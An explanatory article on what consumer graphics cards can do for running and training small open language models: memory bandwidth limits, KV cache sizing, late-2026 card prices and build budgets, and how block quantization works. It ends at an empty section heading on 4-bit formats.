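# Running and training small open language models on consumer graphics cards: what a budget buys and what quantization changes

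## What does a language model need from a graphics card?

The makers of an open language model publish its learned numbers, called parameters, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. That hardware is usually a graphics card, or GPU. Running a language model is almost entirely multiplication of large tables of numbers, and graphics cards can do thousands of multiplications at once because drawing video games requires similar arithmetic. Companies that serve millions of users buy cards designed for data centers. Hobbyists and small laboratories mostly use gaming cards, which run much the same software and work well for small models (roughly 1 to 35 billion parameters). A card's performance depends on how much memory it has, how fast it can read that memory, and how fast it can calculate.

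### Tokens, parameters and number formats

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Capitalization and spaces matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it are different tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To write, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

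A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Qwen3-8B, a typical small model, has 8.2 billion of them in 36 layers. Most makers release their models in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight: one bit for the sign, eight for the magnitude and seven for the digits. BF16 covers the same range as the older 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant digits, which is enough. FP16 also takes two bytes but has a smaller range and more precision. FP8 takes one byte and FP4 half a byte. Converting a finished model to a smaller format like these is one kind of quantization, and it reduces the model's quality somewhat.

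Smaller formats save memory, and recent cards also calculate faster in them. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090, its largest current gaming card, at 209.5 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 1,676 trillion in FP4. The same table also lists 3,352 trillion for FP4, but that figure assumes that half the model's weights are zero in a regular pattern, which is true of few published language models. A buyer who compares cards by their largest figures can overestimate BF16 speed by a factor of sixteen.

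### Inference, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Inference means using a finished model without changing its weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights, has the model repeatedly predict the next token of real text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The Qwen team trained its models this way on 36 trillion tokens, most of them general text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, and then trained them in further stages to reason and follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues to adjust a finished model's weights using a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand answers in the style the user wants.

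Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. In inference, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also has to work out how each weight contributed to the error, which brings the total to about six operations. NVIDIA's *qwen3 8b* training record, from July 2026, is consistent with this estimate. Each H100, a data-center card, processed 10,456 tokens per second. Multiplying that by six operations and 8.2 billion weights gives 514 trillion operations per second, and NVIDIA recorded 513 trillion. At that pace, a single H100 would need about 109 years to train on 36 trillion tokens. Training also takes more memory than inference because the card has to hold several more numbers for each weight it adjusts.

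### Why bandwidth limits decode

The card's memory capacity determines whether a model fits. Software can leave part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the card then waits for data over a much slower connection. Once the model fits, speed depends on which of the two phases of inference is running.

The first phase is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. In each layer it computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, which are lists of numbers used to process later tokens. The software saves them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The second phase is decode, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before it. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill is often limited by arithmetic and decode by memory.

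Take one user and Qwen3-8B in BF16. The weights fill 16.4 GB, and the RTX 5090's on-chip cache holds about 0.1 GB. So for every token the card fetches the whole model from graphics memory, uses each weight once, and has to fetch it all again for the next token. Each weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations, which makes one operation per byte. But the card reads 1,792 GB per second and calculates at 209.5 trillion operations per second, so it could do about 117 operations in the time that it takes to read one byte. More than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. The speed of decode then follows from a division:

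time per token ≥ (weights + KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

With little text in the cache this gives 16.4 ÷ 1,792, or 9.2 milliseconds, and therefore at most 109 tokens per second. A card with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would do no better. (That the card reads every weight is a slight exaggeration. Some 622 million of Qwen3-8B's weights form a lookup table with a row for each vocabulary entry, and a token needs only its own row. Leaving the table out raises the ceiling to about 118.)

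Real programs come fairly close to this limit on a gaming card. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) compared three inference engines, the programs that run a model, on one RTX 5090 with the smaller Qwen3-4B in 16 bits. It reports peak decode speeds of 164 to 171 tokens per second, and the engines reached 73% to 75% of the speed the bandwidth allows when generating answers of 8,192 tokens. Three-quarters of the speed given by the division above is a sensible first guess for a good engine, though it rests on one card and one model.

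The guess can be far off on cards with faster memory. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four data-center cards. With Qwen2.5-7B and a short context, the slow L4 (300 GB/s) reached 81% of its limit and the H100 (3,350 GB/s) only 27%. Chen attributes the gap to the time the processor takes to launch the hundreds of small programs that make up each step, which matters more when reading memory takes less time. Recording the launch sequence once and replaying it supports this explanation, since it made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster. But the H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds per step, where bandwidth alone would have allowed about 4. Software probably accounts for at least part of the remaining gap too. The engines in *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* reached 64% to 67% of the limit on a B200,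 which has even faster memory, although they ran a 32-billion-parameter model, and fixed delays take up a smaller share of each step in a larger model.

### Why arithmetic limits prefill

During prefill, the card reads each weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, it performs about 8,192 operations per byte read, far above the 117 at which arithmetic speed becomes the RTX 5090's limit. At two operations per weight per token, a model with four billion weights needs about 66 trillion operations to process this prompt, which would take 0.31 seconds at the card's rated speed. This estimate excludes the work of comparing tokens with one another. The three engines took 0.32 to 0.43 seconds. Per token, they were more than a hundred times as fast in prefill as in decoding.

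Very short and very long prompts are exceptions to this rule. A prompt of a few dozen tokens reuses each weight too few times, and *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialized inference chips, finds that bandwidth matters more again at around 64 tokens. Very long prompts also make bandwidth matter more, because comparing every token with every earlier one moves a lot of data. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) puts the turning point at about 10,000 tokens. Training, like prefill, processes many tokens at once, which is why the H100 in NVIDIA's record could sustain about half of its rated 989 trillion operations per second.

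### What batching changes

Decoding for one user leaves arithmetic capacity unused because the card uses each weight it reads for only one token. The card can use more of that capacity by processing several users' requests together in a batch. With 16 requests in the batch, it reads each weight once and uses it for 16 new tokens, which takes little extra time. By the simple count, an RTX 5090 could keep adding requests with little extra time up to a batch of about 117 in BF16.

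In practice the gains from batching shrink sooner. In *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), Recasens, Agullo and colleagues ran the small model OPT-2.7B on an H100 and raised the batch size from 1 to 256. Total output rose only about 34 times, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. Requests share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, and the card must read all the caches at every step. Recasens and colleagues conclude that large batches stay limited by memory, whereas *SPAD* finds that decode becomes sensitive to arithmetic speed at large batch sizes. Both findings may well be right for the models concerned, since *Mind the Memory Gap* tested OPT and Llama 2 models, whose caches are unusually large by today's standards.

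Gaming cards also produce more tokens in total when they handle more requests at once, though each request runs slower. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, served a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B from one RTX 5090, with contexts of about 2,000 tokens. Going from 16 simultaneous requests to 64 raised the total from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second, while the speed for each user fell from 57.5 to 28.1 tokens per second. This doesn't help someone chatting alone, but a small office, or a program that sends many requests at once, can get much more work out of the same card.

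### How much memory inference takes

The memory that a model needs for inference is a sum:

memory = weights + KV cache + working space

The weights are the easy part. Hugging Face's *Qwen3 8B* model card gives 8.2 billion parameters, and at two bytes each they make 16.4 GB. The files on Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B* download page also total 16.4 GB. (Some programs count in units of 1,024 and will display the same files as 15.3.)

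For the KV cache one needs the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

Each layer compares tokens using parallel units called heads. The configuration file that Hugging Face hosts for Qwen3-8B lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and BF16, which uses 2 bytes per number. The cache holds both keys and values, so each token of text takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. A text of 32,768 tokens, the longest the model handles without special settings, takes 4.8 GB.

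| Text in the cache | KV cache | Weights plus cache |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.6 GB | 17.0 GB |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.2 GB | 17.6 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 4.8 GB | 21.2 GB |
| 131,072 tokens, or four users with 32,768 each | 19.3 GB | 35.7 GB |

On a 32 GB card, the weights leave room for three users with full contexts, or about fifty with 2,048 tokens each, not counting working space. Memory capacity therefore limits the batch size, which in turn limits the card's total output.

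Cache size varies considerably between models. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads, which do the looking up, and every four share one KV head. Without sharing, its cache would be four times as large. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) calculates 512 KiB per token for the original LLaMA 7B, which does not share KV heads, 128 KiB for Mistral 7B and 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B. The same calculation gives 144 KiB for Qwen3-8B. Newer designs reduce the cache further, so the formula overestimates its size. In Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, according to *ArchSpace* (2026), only one layer in four keeps keys and values for the entire text. The other layers in OLMo 3 look back at most 4,096 tokens, and those in Qwen3.5 use a method whose memory does not grow with the text. If Qwen3-8B followed the OLMo 3 pattern, its 4.8 GB cache would shrink to about 1.7 GB.

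Working space, which holds the intermediate results of the card's computations, is harder to predict because it depends on the software as much as on the model. In one of Chen's runs, with Qwen2.5-7B and 8,192 tokens, the weights and cache took 15.7 GB, but the program's memory use peaked at 23.2 GB, nearly all of a 24 GB card. One likely cause is the table of scores. Storing a four-byte score for each of about 152,000 vocabulary entries at each of 8,192 positions takes 5 GB, although generating text requires only the scores for the last position. Engines designed for serving skip the other positions and need far less working space, but they still need some, so a model whose weights and cache exactly fill a card will not run on it.

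### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large weight tables in its layers with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The card must still store all the model's weights.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token. *BOSCH* (2026) lists it at 30.5 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. In BF16 it would take up 61 GB, about twice what an RTX 5090 holds, but each token requires reading only about 6 GB, less than half of what Qwen3-8B needs. Such models suit a machine with plenty of memory and a single user. In a batch, different tokens use different experts, so the card reads much more of the model at each step.

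### What separates gaming cards from data-center cards

Data-center cards have more memory than gaming cards. An A100 or H100 has 80 GB, while the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The RTX 5090's GB202 chip can support more. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* analysis notes that NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses the same chip with slightly more of it enabled and has 96 GB.

Gaming cards use GDDR memory chips, which sit around the processor on the circuit board. Large data-center cards use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. In most generations, each stack has 1,024 data connections. The H100 has five stacks, for a total of 5,120 connections. The RTX 5090 has only 512 but makes up some of the difference by running each one faster. The H100 has 1.9 times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090 and 4.7 times its BF16 arithmetic speed, so a gaming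 card is a much better substitute in decode than in prefill or training. Some data-center cards also use GDDR, including the L4, whose 300 GB/s is less than half the bandwidth of a mid-range RTX 5070.

H100s exchange data with each other over NVLink at 450 GB/s in each direction, while RTX 5090s have to use the computer's PCI Express slots, at about 64 GB/s. This difference matters a great deal when several cards train one model and must keep their weights synchronized, but hardly at all when the model fits on one card. Data-center cards like the H100 also cost many times as much as consumer cards.

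## What do the cards cost, and how many does a budget buy?

Gaming cards became much more expensive during 2026. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a suggested price of $1,999. By the end of November 2026 it cost $6,500, according to TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026), which advises readers not to buy any card if they can avoid it. Prices of most other cards have risen less, but unevenly, so the best value in late 2026 is often not the card that guides recommended in the spring.

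### Prices card by card

NVIDIA sells its gaming cards as GeForce RTX, AMD as Radeon RX and Intel as Arc. The Radeon AI PRO R9700 and the Arc Pro B70 are workstation cards, but they cost little enough at launch for hobbyists to consider them. The memory, bandwidth and power figures in the table below are the makers' specifications, and the last two columns show the latest US street price per unit of memory and per unit of bandwidth.

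| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Launch price | Latest US price (2026) | $ per GB | $ per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | 180 W | $429 | $730 (Aug) | 46 | 1.63 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | 300 W | $749 | $1,050 (Aug) | 66 | 1.17 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | 360 W | $999 | $1,799 (29 Nov) | 112 | 1.87 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 | $6,500 (29 Nov) | 203 | 3.63 |
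| RTX 3090, used | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 350 W | $1,499 | $800–1,000 (rough) | 33–42 | 0.85–1.07 |
| RTX 4090, used | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 450 W | $1,599 | – | – | – |
| RX 9060 XT 16GB | 16 GB | 320 GB/s | 160 W | $349 | $460 (Aug) | 29 | 1.44 |
| RX 9070 | 16 GB | 640 GB/s | 220 W | $549 | $630 (Aug) | 39 | 0.98 |
| RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | 640 GB/s | 304 W | $599 | $750 (Aug) | 47 | 1.17 |
| AI PRO R9700 | 32 GB | 640 GB/s | 300 W | $1,299 | – | – | – |
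| Arc B580 | 12 GB | 456 GB/s | 190 W | $249 | $310 (Aug) | 26 | 0.68 |
| Arc Pro B70 | 32 GB | 608 GB/s | 230 W | $949 | $2,043 (29 Nov) | 64 | 3.36 |

The August prices come from TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026). TechSpot uses the price of the cheapest model of each card in stock, so most versions cost more. The RTX 5080 figure is a sale price, and the next-cheapest models cost hundreds of dollars more (Kampman, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*, 2026). The B70 figure is the price of one ASUS card on Amazon, from Tech Stories Online's *ASUS UGen Intel Arc Pro B70 32GB* (2026). The RTX 4090 and the R9700 have no dependable US price for late 2026. At its launch price, the R9700 would cost $41 per gigabyte, making it a better buy than the B70 is now.

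The August prices are now too low. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (November 2, 2026) found that card prices had risen 35% in three months. They rose 15% in the first month, so the average price rose roughly another 17% between August and October (1.35 ÷ 1.15). If each card rose by that much, an RTX 5060 Ti 16GB would cost about $860, an RTX 5070 Ti $1,230, an RX 9060 XT 16GB $540, an RX 9070 $740, an RX 9070 XT $880 and a B580 $360.

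These estimates are based on an average across ten countries, and individual cards differ widely from it. The cheapest RTX 5060 rose only from $450 in August to $460 in late November, while the slower RTX 5050 rose from $300 to $450. The estimate for the RX 9070 XT has some independent support. On November 22, TechFuel HQ, which publishes the *GPU Price Index* (2026), reported that the RTX 5080 cost $1,220 more than the RX 9070 XT. If the RTX 5080 cost $2,000 to $2,100 that week, the RX 9070 XT cost $780 to $880.

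### Which cards are good value for language models

Reviewers rank cards by how fast they run games, which depends heavily on arithmetic speed. Text generation depends on memory bandwidth, so the ranking for it is different. The RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT have the same amount of memory and the same bandwidth, so their maximum speed for generating text is the same. The XT would read long prompts faster, but the cheaper RX 9070 is the better buy for someone who mostly chats with a model. Likewise, the RTX 5080 costs nearly 50% more than the RTX 5070 Ti but has only 7% more bandwidth and no more memory.

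The B580 is the cheapest card by either measure, but it has only 12 GB, so running a large model on B580s means splitting it among several cards. Qwen3-8B in BF16 takes 16.4 GB, which is too much for any 12 GB or 16 GB card. The cheapest single card in the table that holds it is a used RTX 3090.

The B70 and the RTX 5090 both have 32 GB of memory, but the B70 has about a third of the bandwidth at about a third of the price. The two cards cost nearly the same per GB/s, so the B70 is a cheap way to fit a larger model but not to run it quickly. Price per gigabyte also leaves out software support, which is broader for NVIDIA's cards than for AMD's or Intel's.

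The RTX 5090's price per gigabyte of memory has risen from $62 at launch to $203. The 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 would now be cheaper per gigabyte than the 5090 at any price under $19,500.

### How prices rose

Graphics card prices were lowest in November 2025, according to a mid-year survey by TechSpot (2026). An RTX 5060 Ti 16GB then cost $400, slightly less than its launch price. An earlier survey by TechSpot (2026) lists the RTX 5070 at $480 that month, about $70 below launch. Launch prices are therefore a fair baseline for most cards, because people could buy at those prices. The RTX 5090 is an exception, since it already cost roughly $2,700.

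| | RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | RX 9070 XT | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (2025) | $429 | $599 | $999 | $1,999 |
| November 2025 | $400 | about $580 | $1,000 | about $2,700 |
| February 2026 | $500 | $700 | $1,400 | $3,500 |
| July 2026 | $570 | $690 | $1,250 | $3,980 |
| August 2026 | $730 | $750 | $1,550 | $4,900 |
| Late November 2026 | – | – | $1,799 | $6,500 |

Prices rose in two waves. Between November 2025 and February 2026, card prices rose by an average of 15% worldwide, and Tom's Hardware observed that the $1,000 that had bought an RTX 5080 now bought only an RTX 5070 Ti. Prices then held steady for some months, though the RTX 5080 was $150 cheaper by July. The second wave began in August, when the average price rose 15% in a month, with GeForce cards up 19% and Radeon cards up 11%. TechSpot measured a further 7% rise in September, and its three-month figure implies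 a rise of about 10% in October.

Prices for high-end NVIDIA cards kept rising through the autumn. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) reported that price on September 1. At the end of October, Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* that the RTX 5080 cost more than the RTX 5090 had at launch. The $1,799 sale a month later is the only sign of falling prices among these figures, and a discount on one model is weak evidence of a wider decline.

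Advice about the B70 went out of date quickly. Intel launched the card on March 25, 2026 at $949. On July 2, *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPUs are so expensive* (Amir, 2026) called it a bargain for AI because four cards, with 128 GB in total, cost less than $3,800. Seven weeks later, *Arc Pro B70 prices jumped* (Popular AI, 2026) reported one model at $1,300 and another at $1,779. At the late-November price of $2,043 each, four cards cost $8,172.

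Prices outside the United States have followed a similar course. In August, however, US buyers paid 55% over the launch price for an RTX 5080, compared with an average of 38% in the ten countries that TechSpot tracks. The markup on the RTX 5090 was about the same everywhere.

### Why prices rose

Graphics memory, system memory and the HBM in data-center cards are all forms of DRAM, and a few companies make nearly all of it. AI companies buy enormous quantities and pay well, which leaves less production for everything else. Wccftech (2026) reported in February that the shortage had led NVIDIA and AMD to adjust their supply of each card model, partly according to how much memory it carries. In November TechSpot named AI's demand for chips, memory costs, and the makers' preference for more profitable business hardware as causes.

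By August, card prices had risen by about as much as more expensive memory would produce. Cards with 16 GB (the RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5070 Ti) cost about $300 more than at launch, the 12 GB RTX 5070 cost $250 more, and two 8 GB cards cost $120 to $150 more, or between $15 and $21 per gigabyte. TechSpot had earlier estimated that if graphics memory tripled in price, 16 GB NVIDIA cards would rise by at least $250 and 12 GB cards by about $200.

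Memory costs explain much less of the RTX 5090's price increase. At $19 per gigabyte, its 32 GB would have added about $600 by August, but the card had risen by $2,900. Most of the increase must come from strong demand, short supply or both. TechSpot attributes the price largely to the card's AI performance and its 32 GB of memory. The RTX 5080 also rose $250 more than other 16 GB cards, and it became the top card most gamers could realistically buy as the RTX 5090 grew scarce.

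Buyers pay more for extra memory than it costs to make. The RTX 5060 Ti comes in 8 GB and 16 GB versions that are otherwise identical. NVIDIA charged $50 for the extra 8 GB at launch, but by August the difference was $230, or $29 per gigabyte. The equivalent gap for AMD's RX 9060 XT had grown only from $50 to $100, which helps explain why that card offers the cheapest 16 GB. AMD uses the older GDDR6 memory, while NVIDIA's current cards use GDDR7, and TechSpot also points to differences in profit margins. TechSpot's November survey found Radeon prices catching up, so the 17% adjustment above may be too small for AMD's cards.

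### Confirmed prices and rumors about supply

TechSpot puts the RTX 5090 at $6,500, and Canadian sellers have asked for more. *Canadian scalper places 40+ Nvidia RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 23 that a reseller was asking the equivalent of more than $6,600 each for over 40 cards. The retailer Memory Express was asking even more, 10,000 Canadian dollars for one card.

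Reports of where the cards are going are much less certain. In September, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported that companies were putting gaming cards into servers. Three days later, Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, cautioned that the photographs behind the story may have been AI-generated. NVIDIA's driver license has prohibited this use since 2017, though it does not stop anyone from buying the cards. The story is plausible given the price, but the price isn't evidence for it, because a cut in production would also raise prices.

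There are also rumors of such a cut. In November, TechSpot cited reports that RTX 5090 supply was severely constrained, and TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* repeated a rumor that NVIDIA was about to discontinue the card. The PC maker's warning is firmer evidence, because a company that buys cards in volume learns about price increases early. It expected high prices to last for some time. Buyers have little reason to wait for something better, since TechSpot found no significant new gaming cards at the end of 2026, and a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 is only a possibility for 2027.

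### The used market

For years the standard advice to hobbyists was to buy a used RTX 3090. It came out in September 2020 and has 24 GB of memory and more bandwidth than an RTX 5070 Ti. Local AI Master's *Used GPU Buying Guide for AI* (2026) still recommended it on April 23, 2026. The guide's writer had paid $720 for one in late 2024 and found that the same amount bought a slightly worse one in April 2026. That April price is the latest US price with a definite month.

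Other guides give different prices for a used RTX 3090, and some contain errors. CraftRigs (2026) gave $650 to $750 early in the year and called it "almost certainly the floor". But the same article dates the RTX 50 series launch to January 2026, a year late, and puts the RTX 5090 at 40% above its launch price, while TechSpot's February figure was 75% above. On the same site, Garcia (2026), in *RTX 3090 for Local LLMs in 2026*, put the used price at $800 to $1,000. Garcia describes the card as six years past its launch, which suggests the article was written in the second half of 2026.

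Two reports point to the higher range. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) found that the RX 7900 XTX, AMD's older 24 GB card and the 3090's closest rival, rose 27% in price over six weeks of tracking up to late September. *厂商打折促销二手RTX3080Ti* (青山, 2026) reported that the Japanese shop OLIOSPEC had a used RTX 3090 on sale in August for 198,000 yen, roughly $1,300. That card was water-cooled and sold by a dealer, so a private seller in the United States would probably have asked less. The shop had just sold out of used RTX 3080 Ti cards at 63,800 yen, about a third of the price. The 3080 Ti has nearly the same bandwidth as the 3090 but half the memory, so buyers on the used market, too, pay mostly for memory capacity.

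A reasonable budget for a used RTX 3090 in December 2026 is $1,000, give or take perhaps $200. A used card is also riskier than a new one, because many RTX 3090s spent years mining cryptocurrency and most are out of warranty.

### What the rest of the machine needs

A card needs a computer around it, and the cost of that computer depends mainly on the number of cards.

The power supply has to cover the cards, another 150 to 250 watts for the other parts, and some margin for brief spikes. NVIDIA recommends a 1,000-watt supply for a single RTX 5090. Four RTX 3090s draw 1,400 watts at their standard setting, so together with the other parts they would overload an ordinary US household circuit, which delivers about 1,440 watts continuously. Owners can set a lower power limit in software. Local AI Master's guide describes running a 3090 at 220 watts around the clock, and four cards at that setting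 draw 880 watts. A lower limit reduces arithmetic speed more than memory speed, so it slows decode less than training.

Motherboard slots are the next obstacle. An ordinary desktop motherboard has one slot with a full-speed connection to the processor, and better boards can split that connection between two cards. Connecting four cards at good speed usually takes a workstation or server motherboard and processor. Many gaming cards are also three slots thick and cover the slots next to them, so builders use extension cables and open frames or choose thinner cards. ASUS's version of the B70 works well beside other cards because it takes up two slots and blows its hot air out of the back of the case. Cooling matters because nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and a four-card machine at full load warms a room about as much as an electric heater.

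System memory has become more expensive for the same reason as graphics memory. For a single-card machine, 32 GB can be enough, but a machine with several cards needs more because the software often loads a model into system memory before copying the weights to the cards. Rising prices also make complete build guides unreliable. TechFuel HQ still lists a $2,500 gaming computer built around an RTX 5080, though the card alone would now cost about $1,800.

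Besides the cards themselves, the budgets below assume $900 for the rest of a one-card machine, $1,200 for a two-card machine and $3,000 for a four-card machine. These are round planning figures, and a buyer who reuses old parts or buys a used server could spend much less.

### Four budgets

The smallest budget covers only a card for a desktop the buyer already owns. The other three also cover the machine. Total bandwidth is the sum over all cards, and software reaches it only when every card reads at once. The rows for December 2026 use the estimated prices above.

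| Budget | Prices | Cards | Cost | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | December 2026, used | 1 × RTX 3090 | $1,000 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s |
| | December 2026, new | 1 × RX 9070 | $740 | 16 GB | 640 GB/s |
| | Launch | 1 × Arc Pro B70 | $949 | 32 GB | 608 GB/s |
| $2,500 | December 2026, used | 1 × RTX 3090 | $1,900 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s |
| | December 2026, new | 2 × RX 9060 XT 16GB | $2,280 | 32 GB | 640 GB/s |
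| | Launch | 2 × RX 9070 XT | $2,398 | 32 GB | 1,280 GB/s |
| $7,000 | December 2026, used | 4 × RTX 3090 | $7,000 | 96 GB | 3,744 GB/s |
| | December 2026, new | 4 × RX 9070 | $5,960 | 64 GB | 2,560 GB/s |
| | Launch | 2 × RTX 5090 | $5,198 | 64 GB | 3,584 GB/s |
| | Launch | 4 × Arc Pro B70 | $6,796 | 128 GB | 2,432 GB/s |
| $15,000 | December 2026, used | 8 × RTX 3090 in two machines | $14,000 | 192 GB | 7,488 GB/s |
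| | December 2026, new | 2 × RTX 5090 | $14,200 | 64 GB | 3,584 GB/s |
| | December 2026, new | 4 × Arc Pro B70 | $11,172 | 128 GB | 2,432 GB/s |
| | Launch | 4 × RTX 5090 | $10,996 | 128 GB | 7,168 GB/s |

For $1,000, a used RTX 3090 is the best choice for both memory and bandwidth, if the buyer accepts the risk of buying used and can find one at that price. A buyer with two free slots could instead get two new B580s for about $720. Together they have the same 24 GB and nearly the same bandwidth, but even a mid-sized model has to be split across them. At launch prices, $1,000 was enough for a 32 GB card.

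The $2,500 budget is the most awkward because, after paying for the machine, the buyer can afford one RTX 3090 but not a second, with $600 left over. Two RX 9060 XTs provide more memory than one 3090 but are slow because each has only about a third of its bandwidth. A buyer who already has a suitable machine could spend the full amount on two RTX 3090s, which together have 48 GB of memory and 1,872 GB/s of bandwidth.

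A complete machine with one RTX 5090 now costs about $7,400, so a $7,000 budget no longer covers it. At launch prices, that budget covered a machine with two of the cards and left $1,800. It would still have covered two in November 2025, when each cost about $2,700. The budget now buys a machine with four used RTX 3090s, which together have more memory and slightly more bandwidth than two RTX 5090s, but the cards are old and the machine is elaborate. The same machine would have cost $5,880 in the spring, when the cards were $720 each. A simpler machine with two new B70s costs about $5,300. The two cards have 64 GB in total, the same as four RX 9070s, but less than half the bandwidth.

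The two RTX 5090s that fit into $15,000 are poor value. Four RTX 5070 Tis have the same total memory and bandwidth, and would cost about $7,900 including their machine. The RTX 5090s keep an advantage with any model that fits in 32 GB but not in 16 GB, since a single card can run it alone. Four B70s have twice as much memory as the two RTX 5090s for $3,000 less. Eight RTX 3090s have even more, but they would be split between two machines that would have to exchange data over a network and should run on separate household circuits.

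## How does quantization fit a model into a card's memory?

In BF16, even Qwen3-8B is slightly too large for a 16 GB card, and a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB, more than any gaming card has. Quantization lets both fit on cheaper cards by storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the conversion program rounds each weight to the nearest one. To keep the rounding errors small, it chooses the 16 values separately for each small group of weights, called a block.

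### Rounding with one scale per block

The simplest method stores each weight as a small whole number and keeps one scale factor for the whole block. For example, a block might contain the eight weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.04, 0.44, −0.70, 0.23, −0.08 and 0.56. The largest absolute value is 0.70. Dividing it by 7, the largest whole number used in this example, gives a scale of 0.10. The software then divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result, so −0.31 becomes −3.1 and then −3. When the model runs, the software multiplies −3 by the scale and gets −0.30.

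The last three columns of the table repeat the calculation after the eighth weight has grown from 0.56 to 5.60.

| Weight | Stored | Restored | Error | Stored, with outlier | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
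| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −1 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| −0.08 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.56, then 5.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 7 | 5.60 | 0.00 |

Without the outlier, the average error is 0.025, about 8% of the average weight. This is a quarter of a step, as expected because rounding errors usually spread evenly between zero and half a step. An extra bit doubles the number of levels and halves the step, which roughly halves the average error. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the same relation using variance, which falls to about a quarter with each added bit.

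The outlier raises the scale from 0.10 to 0.80. The outlier keeps its value, but five of the other seven weights become zero, and the average error of those seven rises nearly eightfold. If the eight weights are split into two blocks of four, the first block gets its own scale of about 0.063 and has an average error of 0.008, so only the three weights that share the outlier's block are rounded more coarsely. In Qwen3.8-27B, a recent Alibaba model, many of the weight tables have rows of 5,120 weights. A single outlier would coarsen the other 5,119 weights in its row if they all shared one scale, but only 31 others with blocks of 32.

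### Bits per weight

Small blocks need more scales, and the scales take up memory:

bits per weight = bits per stored value + (bits for scales ÷ weights in the block)

With a 16-bit scale, the block of eight above uses 4 + 16/8 = 6 bits per weight, so the scale takes up a sixth of the memory quantization saved. Practical formats use larger blocks or smaller scales. Q4_0, the oldest 4-bit format still common in llama.cpp (a free program that runs models on almost any computer), stores 32 weights with one 16-bit scale, so it uses 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per weight. Its 8-bit counterpart, Q8_0, uses 8.5. At 4.5 bits per weight, Qwen3-8B would take 4.6 GB.

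Q4_1 adds a 16-bit offset to each block, which helps when the weights in a block are mostly positive or mostly negative. Without an offset, half of the levels would go unused. Q4_1 uses 5 bits per weight.

### NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4

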